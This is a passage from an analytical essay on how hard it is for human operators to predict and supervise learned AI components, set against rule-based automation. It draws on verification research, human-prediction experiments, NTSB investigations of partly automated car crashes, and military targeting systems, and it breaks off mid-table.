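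Written rules can also produce abrupt changes, as the autothrottle's rule does at 64 knots, but a pilot can learn that number and compare it with the airspeed indicator. An image classifier's boundary depends on thousands of values at once, and a change that people can't see may move an image across it.

Many small changes to an image can add up to change a classifier's answer. An image of 128 by 128 pixels has 16,384 brightness values. Suppose one class leads another by 0.5 points, and each pixel affects this lead with a weight of 0.01. If every pixel changes by 0.005, half a percent of the full brightness range, and each change reduces the lead, the total effect is 16,384 × 0.01 × 0.005, or about 0.8 points. This is enough to flip the answer, although no pixel has changed noticeably. If the same small changes were random, most of their effects would cancel out, and the typical total would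 be only about 0.006 points. Ordinary sensor noise is much less dangerous than a change whose effects add up across many pixels, whether an opponent designs it or the conditions happen to produce it.

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, and the resulting rule for choosing actions is called a policy. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) list complicated decision boundaries among the reasons learned controllers can act unsafely in rare conditions. They also warn that a controller can withstand small disturbances at every step and still reach an unsafe state, because small errors add up. The survey does not measure how often either happens in practice.

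### Confidence that doesn't warn

A classifier could help its operator by showing a confidence score with each answer. The scores are well calibrated if about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are correct. But the usual way of calculating confidence measures how much higher one class scores than the others, not how similar the input is to the training data.

Suppose a classifier has only two classes, missile and aircraft. It gives an object a raw score of 4 for missile and 0 for aircraft, and converts these to a missile confidence of e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁰), or 98%. Another object resembles neither and scores −6 for missile and −10 for aircraft. The confidence is still 98%, because the two scores still differ by 4.

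A displayed confidence level can also match a system's average accuracy while being wrong for each type of case. Suppose a classifier always displays 90.5% confidence. It is correct in 95% of familiar cases, which make up nine-tenths of its work, and in 50% of unfamiliar ones. Its overall accuracy is 90.5%, which matches the display, but in an unfamiliar case the operator would do just as well by tossing a coin.

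There is less evidence for this in radar classifiers than for the background effect. Shaya calls the misidentifications at unfamiliar angles "confident" but reports only which vehicle the network named, so we don't know what confidence score an operator would have seen. The experiment does show that the network named a known vehicle when "unknown" would have been a better answer.

### A limit that training can't remove

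All of these problems make the system's action depend on something that the operator doesn't see. Let z be the information the operator has and a the system's action. The best possible strategy is to know how often each action follows z and always predict the most common one. For that z, the strategy is wrong at the rate

1 − max P(a | z)

where P(a | z) is the probability of action a given z, and "max" picks out the most probable action. To get the average error over everything the operator might see, weight each case by how often it occurs:

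1 − Σ P(z) × max P(a | z)

Statisticians call this the Bayes error. It is a limit for a perfect predictor, and real operators can only do worse.

A group of tracks can look identical on an operator's display, with the same symbol, speed and height, while a learned classifier that also receives the raw radar signal classes 97% of them as missiles and 3% as aircraft. An operator who always expects the classifier to output "missile" will be wrong 3% of the time. Training can bring a novice to that level but no further, because nothing on the display distinguishes the 3%. An operator who tried to guess the exceptions by predicting "aircraft" for a random 3% of the tracks would be wrong more often, 5.8% of the time.

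The 3% is the rate at which the classifier surprises the operator, which may differ from its error rate because it could be right about every one of those aircraft.

Putting more information on the display reduces the 3% error only if it sometimes changes the best prediction. Suppose a new indicator lights up for 10% of the tracks, and the classifier labels 30% of those as aircraft and every other track as a missile. "Missile" is still the best prediction every time, so the error stays at 3%, although the operator now knows when to be less sure. If the indicator instead lights up for 4% of the tracks, and the classifier labels 75% of those as aircraft, the operator can predict "aircraft" whenever it is on, and the error falls to 1%.

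The formula applies equally to rule-based automation, but in Degani's car, and in the autopilot that he and Heymann analysed, the missing information was a single fact. Displaying it would have reduced the error to zero for an operator who knew the rules. A radar classifier's decision may depend on any combination of its 16,384 pixels, and its designers often don't know which combinations matter. They could show the operator the whole image, but a person would not extract the same information from it.

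### How slowly experience teaches

Operators might learn how a component behaves by working with it. If it surprises them in a fraction p of cases, the chance of seeing no surprise in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 300 and p = 1%, this is about 5%. So an operator who has seen 300 cases without a surprise can be 95% confident only that the surprise rate is below about 1%.

The upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases, so ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 cases. The Dutch pilots surveyed about automation surprises typically flew 28 flights a month. At that rate, 300 flights take almost 11 months and 3,000 take about nine years.

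An operator's past cases are a good guide to a learned component's behaviour only if they are independent of each other and resemble the next case. In practice, experience often repeats itself. Shaya refused to divide radar images randomly between training and testing because views of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly duplicates. Similarly, 300 flights over the same route may contain much less than 300 flights' worth of information. If an operator's 300 cases are instead spread evenly over 30 kinds of situation, there are only ten of each, and ten cases without a surprise are compatible with a surprise rate of up to 26%. Retraining the component can make even this experience out of date.

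People need far fewer examples to learn behaviour that follows a rule. A pilot who learns the 64-knot rule can apply it to every later take-off, without having to see 300 take-offs first. When a learned component surprises its operator, the operator finds out that their mental model is wrong in that case, but not how far the error extends.

### What happens to the state-machine check

Rushby's method for finding mode confusion starts from a list of the machine's states and transitions. A neural network doesn't come with such a list, though engineers can still check some of its properties directly.

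Marzari and colleagues describe the simplest check with a robot that can go forward, left or right. An obstacle is straight ahead, so the robot must not choose "forward". Engineers define a region X containing that sensor reading and all readings within a small distance of it, to allow for noise. They also define a set Y of forbidden outputs. The controller f fails the check if

there is an x in X for which f(x) is in Y.

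A solver can search for an input that makes the network produce a specified unwanted output, and any input it finds gives engineers a concrete example to study. But the worst-case time for an exact search grows exponentially with the size of the network. Faster methods calculate bounds on the network's possible outputs, but these are often too loose to show whether such an input exists. Checking whole sequences of actions also requires a model of the surroundings, which makes the search much larger.

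This check searches around one obstacle, so it can't find problems that nobody has thought to ask about. Rushby's search could, because it covered everything the modelled autopilot could do.

Networks with memory are harder still because their response depends on what happened earlier as well as on the current input, much as Degani's car responded to a speed he had set ten miles before. An exact check would have to cover every memory state the network could reach in use. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that calculating exactly how many of these states lead to bad actions is computationally infeasible under standard assumptions. They instead estimate the proportion by sampling, with a stated margin of error. Their method uses a second learned component to decide which memory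 states are realistic, so its results depend partly on that component.

### Automata extracted from learned behaviour

Engineers can also rebuild a state machine, or automaton, from the component's behaviour. They record many runs, look for histories after which the component behaves the same way, and merge those histories into one state. They can then apply the ordinary checks to this state machine.

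State machines need a small set of distinct inputs, but sensors produce numbers. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that divides these numbers where the system's state tends to change. For a commercial detector of attacks on computer networks, it divided the number of simultaneous connections at 454 and 3,500, and the three previously unnamed ranges became "low", "medium" and "high". On the detector and an autopilot benchmark, the resulting state machines were on average about 42% more accurate than ones based on divisions chosen with expert knowledge, and about half the size. Even people who know a system well can evidently misjudge where its behaviour changes. The detector was easier to model because it already reported one of five named states, which a typical neural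 network does not do.

Ayoughi and colleagues test each state machine on new runs and collect more data if it does badly, but no amount of testing can prove that the machine is correct. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) explains that for any finite set of tests, a different machine would give the same results. For example, a turnstile that jams after its eleventh coin will pass every test that uses ten coins or fewer. Engineers can get a guarantee if they assume a limit on the number of extra states in the real machine, but for a neural network they seldom have grounds for choosing that limit.

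Some behaviour cannot be represented exactly by a finite automaton. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) encountered this limit in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* when modelling the human rather than the machine, by extracting automata from a simulation of human thinking to predict a driver's behaviour. They treat the automaton as an approximation and check any design based on it against the full simulation.

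The most encouraging results come from Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained networks with memory on planning problems in which the controller sees only part of the situation. They then trained a second network to imitate the first using a small, fixed number of memory states, and converted it into an automaton. Three memory states were usually enough:

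| Problem | Network's result | Automaton's result | Possible observations | Combinations of memory state and observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 8.86 | 8.54 | 22 | 66 |
| Drone | 0.61 | 0.58 | 889 | 2,667 |
| Intercept | 1.00 | 0.99 | about 21,000 | about 63,000 |
| Evade | 0.85 | 0.84 | about 158,000 | about 474,000 |

The maze result is a reward score, and the others are probabilities of reaching the goal. The researchers had to estimate the network's results from simulations, but could calculate the automaton's exactly. On harder problems, where one controller had to handle many versions of the environment, the automaton sometimes did much worse than the network. On one of these problems, the gap widened as the network improved, and the researchers traced it to the automaton's limited memory.

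The exact results apply to the automaton, not to the network it came from. If engineers install the automaton in place of the network, operators supervise a machine whose states are listed, but it performs somewhat worse than the network. If they install the network and use the automaton only to describe it, any difference between the two can surprise the operator.

Two controllers can achieve similar results through different actions. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) measures the match more directly, as the percentage of situations in which the extracted controller and the original choose the same action. But an average of 97% would still hide a serious problem if the other 3% were emergencies.

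### Objections

Sarter and Woods found in the simulator that pilots mispredict automation even when it follows written rules. Experts can also misunderstand large rule-based systems. Joshi and colleagues, for example, found that a list of the ways to enter roll mode was incomplete.

This objection rules out any claim that people predict rule-based automation well. The argument that learned components are harder to form a mental model of is about what training and better displays could achieve. A theorem prover completed the list for roll mode, and an instructor could have taught Sarter and Woods's pilots the three ways out of approach mode in a minute. For a learned component, there may be no such list. But if airlines don't teach the rules, their pilots may be no better off with rules than with a network, so the difference could be much smaller in practice than in theory.

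A learned system may also have fewer modes. If one learned controller replaced a dozen autopilot modes, a pilot could no longer confuse two of them, and accidents that begin with selecting the wrong mode would become less likely. Under the formula, a controller that does the expected thing 99% of the time is easier to predict than a set of modes whose display leaves the pilot guessing 10% of the time.

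The number of modes is a poor measure of how much an operator has to know. The extracted controllers for the maze and for Evade both have three memory states, but the maze controller's 66 combinations would fit on one page of a manual, while Evade's 474,000 would fill thousands of pages unless somebody found a simple pattern in them. These controllers can also choose among actions at random, so even an operator who had memorised every entry could not always predict the next action.

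The most practical objection is that engineers can surround a learned component with written rules. A shield, for example, checks each action the component proposes and blocks or changes the unsafe ones. Marzari and colleagues write that shields can guarantee safety during operation, but that researchers have demonstrated them mainly on small problems with distinct states and actions. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes using a written state machine to select which of several learned controllers runs. This restores named modes at the top level, though not inside each controller.

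*Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot-support system that combines fixed rules with learning. The system compares position readings from three sensors. The rules require an alert when the discrepancy is dangerous and forbid one when it is normal. At the two levels in between, the system learns from the pilot's responses whether to alert, and a bar on the display shows in red or green what it has learned. This works because three sensors and two levels make only six combinations to learn, few enough for a display to show easily.

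A formal check of the system found that an unreliable sensor could stay in use if the pilot did not respond to an alert. The check covered a model that included the rules and the messages between pilot and system but left out the learning algorithm. Leaving it out is reasonable if the rules hold whatever the algorithm learns. Such rules limit how bad a surprise can be, which may matter more for safety than making surprises rare.

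The operator still has to predict what the learned component will do within the shield's limits. A shield that permitted only one action would make the system completely predictable, but would leave the component no choice of action. A shield can also surprise the operator when it overrides an action, much as a protection limit on an autopilot can. An operator who can't predict what the component will propose can't predict when the shield will override it.

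A rule can also fail because its inputs are wrong. A rule against driving into obstacles does nothing about an obstacle that a learned detector has missed. Rules are safer when they use information that doesn't come from the learned component. Shaya proposes such a rule for radar images, where the angle of each image is always known. Software could compare that angle with the training angles for every candidate vehicle and pass the image to an analyst if the gap is too large. An operator could understand this rule and predict when it would apply. However, the experiments varied the angle only in steps of 15 degrees, so they can't show how small a gap would be safe.

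## How well people predict learned systems in experiments and on the road

Operators may be able to learn from experience some of the situations a learned component handles badly, even if nobody can give them a list. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with an online game. Objects of different shapes, sizes and colours pass along an assembly line, and a computer adviser called Marvin labels each one as defective or not. The player can accept Marvin's answer or press a "compute" button. Accepting a correct answer earns 4 cents and accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents. Pressing the button always gives the right answer but earns nothing.

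Players couldn't judge the objects themselves, because the researchers had decided at random which ones counted as defective. They could make money only by learning Marvin's error boundary. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One player first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She needed several more mistakes to realise that colour didn't matter, and made most of her wrong decisions before about the 45th round.

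The researchers recruited 25 people for each version through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Players earned more when a single combination of features, such as red squares, described Marvin's errors than when they had to learn two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more features to track. Adding a condition to a single combination made the description longer but raised scores, because it made the errors more specific.

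The consistency of Marvin's errors mattered more. In some versions, Marvin was usually but not always wrong about objects that fitted the pattern, and in one it was also sometimes wrong about objects that didn't.

| Marvin's error rate on objects in the pattern | Error rate on other objects | Average gain from accepting Marvin on other objects | Share of players making the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
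| 100% | 0% | 4 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| 85% | 0% | 4 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| 70% | 0% | 4 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| 85% | 15% | 1 cent | Stayed near 50% |

In the last version, even a player who knew the pattern perfectly would have mispredicted Marvin's errors 15% of the time. But poor learning may not be the only reason players did so badly. With these payments, accepting Marvin's answer is worthwhile only if it is right more than 80% of the time. At 85%, accepting it gains just 1 cent on average, so a cautious player who pressed the button every time gave up very little. The experiment changed the incentive along with the consistency, so it can't fully separate their effects.

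The results probably overstate people's abilities. Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove those who weren't trying, which may also have removed some who tried and failed. Marvin was also a simulation whose errors followed a short formula, and a real classifier's errors may not follow one. The game shows that people can learn a simple, consistent pattern of errors within a few dozen rounds, but struggle when errors also occur outside the pattern.

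What people learn about a system can also go out of date. *Beyond Accuracy* cites earlier work by the same group, in which replacing an adviser with a more accurate one could make the person and adviser perform worse as a team. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of every 100 cases right, and its user knows which ten to handle personally, so the team gets all 100 right. An update raises the classifier's score to 95, but four of its five errors are now in cases it used to get right. The user still handles only the original ten cases, so the team misses those four and gets 96 right. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that developers should therefore keep updates compatible with what users already expect.

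### Predicting a trained game player

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, studied an agent that had learned to play a simple war game they built. The agent has to attack one of four objects on a map, such as an enemy fort, a tank or a friendly town. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its friends are damaged. It played 30,000 games to learn which attacks earned the most points in the long run.

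The researchers recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken a course in AI. Each person predicted the same 14 decisions by the agent, seeing what it did after each prediction. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Accuracy depended mostly on the situation. At four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the people who received no help predicted correctly. At several others, every group did worse than chance, which suggests that people had a definite but wrong idea of how the agent worked, since people with no idea would score about as well as random guessing. At one decision, for instance, 77% wrongly expected the agent to attack an enemy tank, either because the tank was weak or because it threatened a friendly object, which a person might well have protected first. The agent attacked another enemy elsewhere.

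Participants also showed no sign of improving over the 14 decisions. This is limited evidence that practice doesn't help, because there were few decisions and the researchers had chosen varied situations. The player who learned about small circles would still have been making mistakes at that stage.

Scores from different experiments of this kind are hard to compare because the odds of guessing correctly vary. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) analyses the same data alongside predictions from a game with 144 possible actions. A random guess in that game is right less than 1% of the time, so 25% accuracy would be impressive there but is worthless in Anderson's experiment.

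### Generalising from a language model's answers

People who use a language model see its answers to a few questions and use them to decide what else to trust it with. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people make that judgement and whether it is right.

In their example, two models both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at the easier single-variable kind. A user who sees it succeed at multivariable calculus may trust it with all three kinds of question. If the three are equally common, the second model is right only two-thirds of the time. The first model can do less, but a user who trusts it only with arithmetic gets a correct answer every time.

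The researchers ran an online survey to find out how people generalise. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in standard tests of language models.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, their changes were fairly consistent. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would lead people to change their estimates. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. BERT also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong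 answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

Vafa and colleagues then compared these expectations with the answers of eight real models. They scored each model by how well people's expectations matched its performance, and varied how heavily the score counted its wrong answers:

| Confidence a user requires before relying on the model | Alpaca (7B), a small model | GPT-4, the most capable of the eight |
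|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.569 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.379 |

A cautious user who requires 99% confidence cares far more about wrong answers than right ones. For such a user, GPT-4 scored lowest of the eight models and Alpaca scored highest. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can give people false confidence, because people who see good answers to some questions expect good answers to others.

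However, the reversal is only about one percentage point, from a sample of 500 pairs of questions, and it relies on BERT's estimates of what people would believe. The scores themselves are more informative, because they show that people were poor at anticipating the errors of both models. At the 99% setting, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score mostly measures how much people doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong. A score of 0.38 or 0.39 means they would have given those answers a little over a 60% chance of being right.

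All eight models are now old, so these figures don't describe the ones in use today. People also based each judgement on a single earlier answer, whereas regular users see hundreds. But more experience might not solve the problem if errors turn up where people don't expect them. Llama-2 (70B), for example, correctly answered a question about which positions players held after a series of swaps in a football match, then failed on an almost identical one.

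### Do explanations and confidence scores help?

An explanation could show an operator why the system made a particular decision, or it could improve the operator's mental model and so help with later decisions. Anderson and colleagues tested whether explanations improved mental models by dividing participants into four groups. After each decision, one group saw bars showing how many points of each type the agent predicted for each possible attack. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affected those predictions. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

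At the end of the session, the researchers asked everyone to describe how the agent made its decisions. People who had seen both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither. Only eight people noticed one subtle flaw, and all of them had seen the bars. The agent had sometimes attacked friendly objects at random during training, and it had learned to predict penalties for doing so even when it was attacking an enemy.

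The explanations did not consistently improve predictions. They seemed to help with some of the 14 decisions, but on three, people with both explanations did worst and those with none did best. On one of these three, people without explanations used the simple rule that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, which happened to work. Some people with both explanations tried to consider everything and got confused. The group with both explanations also missed 17 deadlines, compared with ten in the other three groups combined.

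A person can therefore get better at describing a system without getting better at predicting it, like the pilots who knew about the autothrottle but failed to apply that knowledge when they needed it.

Knowing more about a system can even make people less careful. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants to write a cover letter with one. Some first watched a video on how to use the assistant, and others watched a version that also explained how it worked. The researchers planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the assistant's suggestions to see who would catch them.

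People who saw the longer video understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. They also tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions. Rismani and colleagues think these people may have trusted the assistant too much because they felt they understood it.

This study tested how well people checked the assistant's suggestions, not how well they predicted its behavior, and there are reasons to be cautious about the result. The researchers had expected the opposite and had seen signs of it in a pilot with eight people, where 11% of the suggestions accepted by those who had seen the longer video contained errors, compared with 22% in the other group. Explaining how a system normally works also does little to help people find faults that have another cause, and the planted mistakes were unusual for a language model, which seldom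 misspells words. Someone who understood how the assistant worked may have had good reason not to look for them.

Other research supports the concern about trust. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues gave people advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, but their decisions were no better than with the advice alone.

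Confidence scores have worked somewhat better. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy reported in 2020 that showing people a classifier's confidence helped them judge when to trust it, but did not by itself make the joint decisions of person and classifier more accurate. An operator who learns that the system is unsure also needs another way to reach the right answer. The compute button provided one in the assembly-line game, but operators often have no equivalent.

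On this evidence, explanations can improve people's understanding and often increase their trust, but they don't reliably help people anticipate errors. The type of explanation probably matters. Anderson's groups saw why the agent preferred one attack to another, and Rismani's participants learned how a writing assistant works. None of them received a description of when the system fails, which Bansal and colleagues suggest developers should try to provide.

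### Drivers of partly automated cars

Experiments usually last an hour or two, and the participants lose a few cents at most. Drivers of partly automated cars supervise them for months, and a mistake can kill someone. These cars steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. The cars detect lanes and other vehicles with cameras and often radar, and carmakers generally use learned components to interpret the camera images.

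The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane of a highway, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia and killed both cars' drivers, who were outside or getting out of their vehicles. Both crashes happened at night, at more than 70 mph, and neither the Mach-Es nor their drivers braked or steered away.

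A driver might fail to react in this situation because he is wrong about whether the system is on or what it can detect, or because he isn't looking.

Drivers using BlueCruise have plenty of opportunity to confuse its two modes. The hands-free mode works only on certain mapped highways, while the hands-required mode works on other roads too. If a driver in hands-free mode accelerates past 80 mph, the car switches to hands-required mode by itself. Different icons on the instrument panel show which mode is active.

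But the San Antonio driver does not seem to have been confused in this way. He correctly told police that BlueCruise was engaged. Recorded data show that earlier in the trip, the car twice changed from hands-free to hands-required mode and displayed a message to hold the wheel, and both times it detected his hands on the wheel within two seconds. The recording ended about five and a half minutes before the crash, so it can't show whether he was equally alert to the mode later.

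Drivers can be wrong about what their car detects. Above 65 mph, the Mach-E's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow down for a stationary vehicle, meaning one that the car's sensors have never detected moving. A car that brakes to a stop in view of the sensors therefore doesn't count as stationary, although to a driver who arrives later it may look the same as one that was already standing there.

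Ford chose this rule because sensors are less reliable at long range and can mistake signs or bridges for stopped vehicles. Braking hard for a bridge could also cause a crash. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but it does not mention the 65 mph limit. A driver who had seen the car stop behind a queue in slower traffic could reasonably expect it to do the same on a highway.

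This was a written rule, and Ford could have explained it in one sentence. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, is harder to explain. It responds only when the combined camera and radar data meet a confidence threshold for a real obstacle. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to react to a stationary vehicle in conditions like those of the two crashes, which happened at high speed in the dark. But Ford could not give an exact cutoff such as 65 mph, because confidence depends on the whole scene.

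So both drivers could easily have been wrong about what their cars would do, but there is no direct evidence that they were. The San Antonio driver refused, through his lawyer, to be interviewed by the NTSB. His earlier conversations with the police and Ford covered what he saw and did, but not whether he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

The evidence for inattention is much stronger. A camera on the steering column recorded where the San Antonio driver was looking. In the last five seconds, he looked at the road three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds in total, and spent most of the rest looking at the central screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. The car travelled about 550 feet in those five seconds, and he was watching the road for at most 44 of those feet. He later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road".

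The car's monitoring system also classified him as attentive during those five seconds, with medium to high confidence. It counted drivers as distracted only after they had looked away continuously for more than five seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. In principle, a driver could look elsewhere 96% of the time without triggering an alert. The system had alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, and each time he could clear the alert with a glance.

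The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, and possibly more so by cannabis, and was driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. The NTSB thinks she was probably also using her phone. The monitoring system could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight.

The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to drivers who failed to respond because they were distracted and relied too much on the automation. The distraction is well supported, especially in San Antonio, because the gaze recording is independent of the crash. Over-reliance is harder to establish. A driver might look at a screen because he believes the car will stop for anything ahead, or because he wants to find a charging station and isn't thinking about the car. His eye movements would be the same in both cases, and drivers of ordinary cars look at their screens too.

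The NTSB recommended better driver monitoring, which could help with distraction whatever its cause, and changes to BlueCruise to reduce speeding. It asked Ford to detect many short glances away from the road as well as long ones. But a driver who sees a stopped car ahead still has to decide whether the automation will respond to it, and monitoring his eyes can't correct a wrong belief about what the automation will do.

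People can know where a system is likely to fail and still not be paying attention when it does. In 2018, Tesla's Autopilot steered a car out of its lane near Mountain View, California, and into a highway barrier, killing the driver. Federal investigators concluded that he was probably distracted by a game on his phone. He had reportedly told his family that Autopilot had steered towards the same barrier on earlier trips. If the family's account is right, he knew that Autopilot could fail there but probably wasn't watching when it did.

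Crash investigations can't show how often drivers mispredict their cars, because a driver who notices the car failing to slow and brakes in time leaves no report. Manufacturers can miss even serious crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. The NTSB concluded that the federal data on such crashes are probably incomplete.

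### Comparisons still to make

None of these experiments compared a learned system with an equally reliable rule-based one. Pilots' poor knowledge of autopilots and participants' poor predictions of Anderson's agent can't substitute for that comparison, because the people, tasks and training all differed. Even comparisons between different patterns of AI errors were rare in earlier research, according to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026).

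A fair comparison could use two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time, one following written rules and the other a trained network. Each would be assigned to a separate group of participants, with the same display, practice and payment. Half of each group would also receive the best available description of when their classifier fails. All participants would then predict what their classifier would answer on new cases and whether it would be right. If rules are easier to predict mainly because somebody can teach them, people who received the description should find the rule-based classifier clearly easier to predict than the network, and the difference should be much smaller among those who didn't.

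These experiments also did not test trained weapon operators. The participants were online workers, students and other volunteers, and two of the studies deliberately chose people who knew little about AI. Trained operators might predict a system better, because they know the task and have used the equipment for longer, or worse, if their training has taught them to trust it, as Patriot crews' training did. Their results could also differ because an online worker who doubted Marvin could press a button to get the right answer without penalty, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and no such option.

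## What this means for supervising weapons with learned components

When a weapon is in automatic engagement mode, its operator can prevent a mistake only if they notice that it is about to attack the wrong target, have enough time to stop it, and make the right decision. A learned component makes all of this harder because operators can't easily find out where it makes errors.

### Where weapons already use learned components

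The best-known examples are small attack drones in the war in Ukraine. Some carry image-recognition software that takes over for the last part of the flight. The pilot marks a target on the video, and the software follows it and steers the drone into it. Drone makers added this largely because jamming often cuts the radio link near the target. While the link works, the pilot can still call off the attack. If it fails, nobody can stop the drone from flying at whatever its software is following. A Patriot crew, by comparison, can still abort an interceptor in flight.

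In the United States, public evidence about target recognition is better for systems in development than for those in service. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office surveyed ten officials, each working on a different weapon or tool that uses AI for tasks such as identifying targets and processing surveillance. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment, which is worrying for learned components whose errors show up only in use. However, some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects.

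The Pentagon maintains that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always "in the loop" for critical operational decisions. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* includes that statement with a Bloomberg report on a revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026. The revised doctrine describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would be much like switching a Patriot battery from semi-automatic to automatic mode, where the operator can veto an engagement but no longer has to approve it.

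Learned components can also affect an attack long before anyone launches a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the military should treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from detecting a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. This makes sense from the operator's point of view. If five learned components work in sequence, each is right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent, all five will be right only about 95% of the time. An operator who sees only the final recommendation can't tell which step went wrong.

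### The chance that a veto works

The chance that an operator stops a wrong engagement is the product of three chances:

P(notices the error) × P(has time to act, having noticed) × P(decides correctly, having noticed in time)

Suppose these are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The product is 0.24, so supervision stops 24% of wrong engagements, even though each chance taken alone is at least even. Suppose also that one engagement in 200 is wrong, and that operators veto 2% of the correct ones by mistake. These numbers are invented and don't describe any real weapon. Over 10,000 engagements, they give the following results:

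| | Goes ahead | Operator vetoes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong engagements | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| Correct engagements | 9,751 | 199 | 9,950 |

Operators make about 17 needless vetoes for every error they stop. If they vetoed engagements at random, they would make 199. They are 12 times as likely to veto a wrong engagement as a correct one, so they aren't being careless. The ratio is poor mainly because wrong engagements are so rare that vetoing even a small share of the correct engagements produces far more needless vetoes than useful ones.

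An average can also hide the conditions in which supervision fails. If half of the errors occur in quiet conditions, when all three chances are 0.9, and half occur during a heavy attack, when they are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, operators stop 73% of the errors in quiet conditions and only 2% during the attack. The overall figure is about 37%, which might seem acceptable to someone who has tested the weapon mostly in quiet conditions.

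### What a poor mental model does to each chance

Operators notice errors by comparing what the weapon does with what they expect it to do. If their mental model is wrong, an error can look normal. Someone who believes a radar classifier recognises trucks by their shape has no reason to doubt it when the trucks move to a new background, although Shaya's experiments suggest it may fail then. On USS Gettysburg, the false belief that IFF was working made a missing reply look like good evidence of a missile.

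A poor mental model also wastes time, because the operator has to work out what the automation is doing before judging whether it is right. Hawley quotes an email from Major General Michael Vane, then commander at Fort Bliss, who described an air-defence crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators may also misjudge how much time they have. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the officer thought he was preparing for a decision to fire, but his order had already caused the launch.

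An operator who notices a problem in time can still make the wrong decision, either dismissing a real warning because they trust the system too much or vetoing a good engagement because they trust it too little. Requiring the operator's consent doesn't solve this. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, which found that the operator in the F/A-18 case approved the system's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". This is difficult to reconcile with Hawley's account, in which the launch was automatic. If the 2019 report is right, the launch required the operator's consent, and that requirement didn't prevent it.

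Moderate changes in all three chances add up to a large difference. The middle row below repeats the earlier example, and the other rows show operators with worse and better mental models, again with invented numbers:

| Mental model | Notices | Has time | Decides correctly | Errors stopped | Correct engagements vetoed | Needless vetoes per error stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 10.5% | 4% | 76 |
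| Middling | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 24% | 2% | 17 |
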